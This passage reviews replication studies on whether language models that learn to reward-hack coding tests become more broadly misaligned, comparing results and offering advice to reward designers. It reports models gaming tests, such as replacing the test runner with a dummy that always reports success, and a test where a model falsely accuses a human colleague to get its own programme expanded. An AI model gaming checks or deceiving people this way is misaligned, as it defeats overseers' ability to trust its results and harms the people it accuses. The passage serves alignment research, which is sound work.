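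Attempts to repeat the result outside Anthropic have produced conflicting findings. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha and colleagues trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to hack, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. Even in the runs they highlighted, misconduct mostly averaged between 4% and 15% across their tests. Much of it came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can get its own programme expanded by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking a rule. One 7-billion-parameter model did so in 65% of trials.

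Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with many different loopholes, and left the models to discover them. One hack replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also hacked more often in unfamiliar tasks, though mostly in ones that resembled their training, but their behaviour barely changed on tests for wider misconduct. Telling a trained model that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable, while continuing to reward it, made no difference either. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had more effect.

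The most recent replication had the opposite result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that the model could pass only by cheating. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompts kept misconduct close to the level in models that hadn't cheated.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models. A model's stated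 opinion of a hack is therefore a poor predictor of how learning the hack will affect its behaviour.

The studies may disagree because only some of them gave the model information about hacking beforehand. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute described the hacks in documents or prompts, and Jose and Stastny gave hints in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov did neither, and suggest that documents about hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and length of training, so this explanation is a guess. Published results may overstate the effect too. An anonymous commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* claims that several earlier attempts to produce the effect failed and were never published, but this is weak evidence.

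All the reinforcement learning experiments rewarded models for passing tests dishonestly. Padding a reply or adding a cheerful farewell is a different kind of behaviour, and none of these studies tested whether it has similar effects. A designer has no good reason to assume that a length reward will make a model malicious. A few tests of honesty and sabotage before and after training are still worthwhile, particularly if the model also does coding or other work that a program checks. If an exploit turns up, fixing the reward is safer than relying on an inoculation prompt. The prompt can make the model learn the exploit faster, and Jose and Stastny note that the AI Security Institute's team found no measurable benefit from it.
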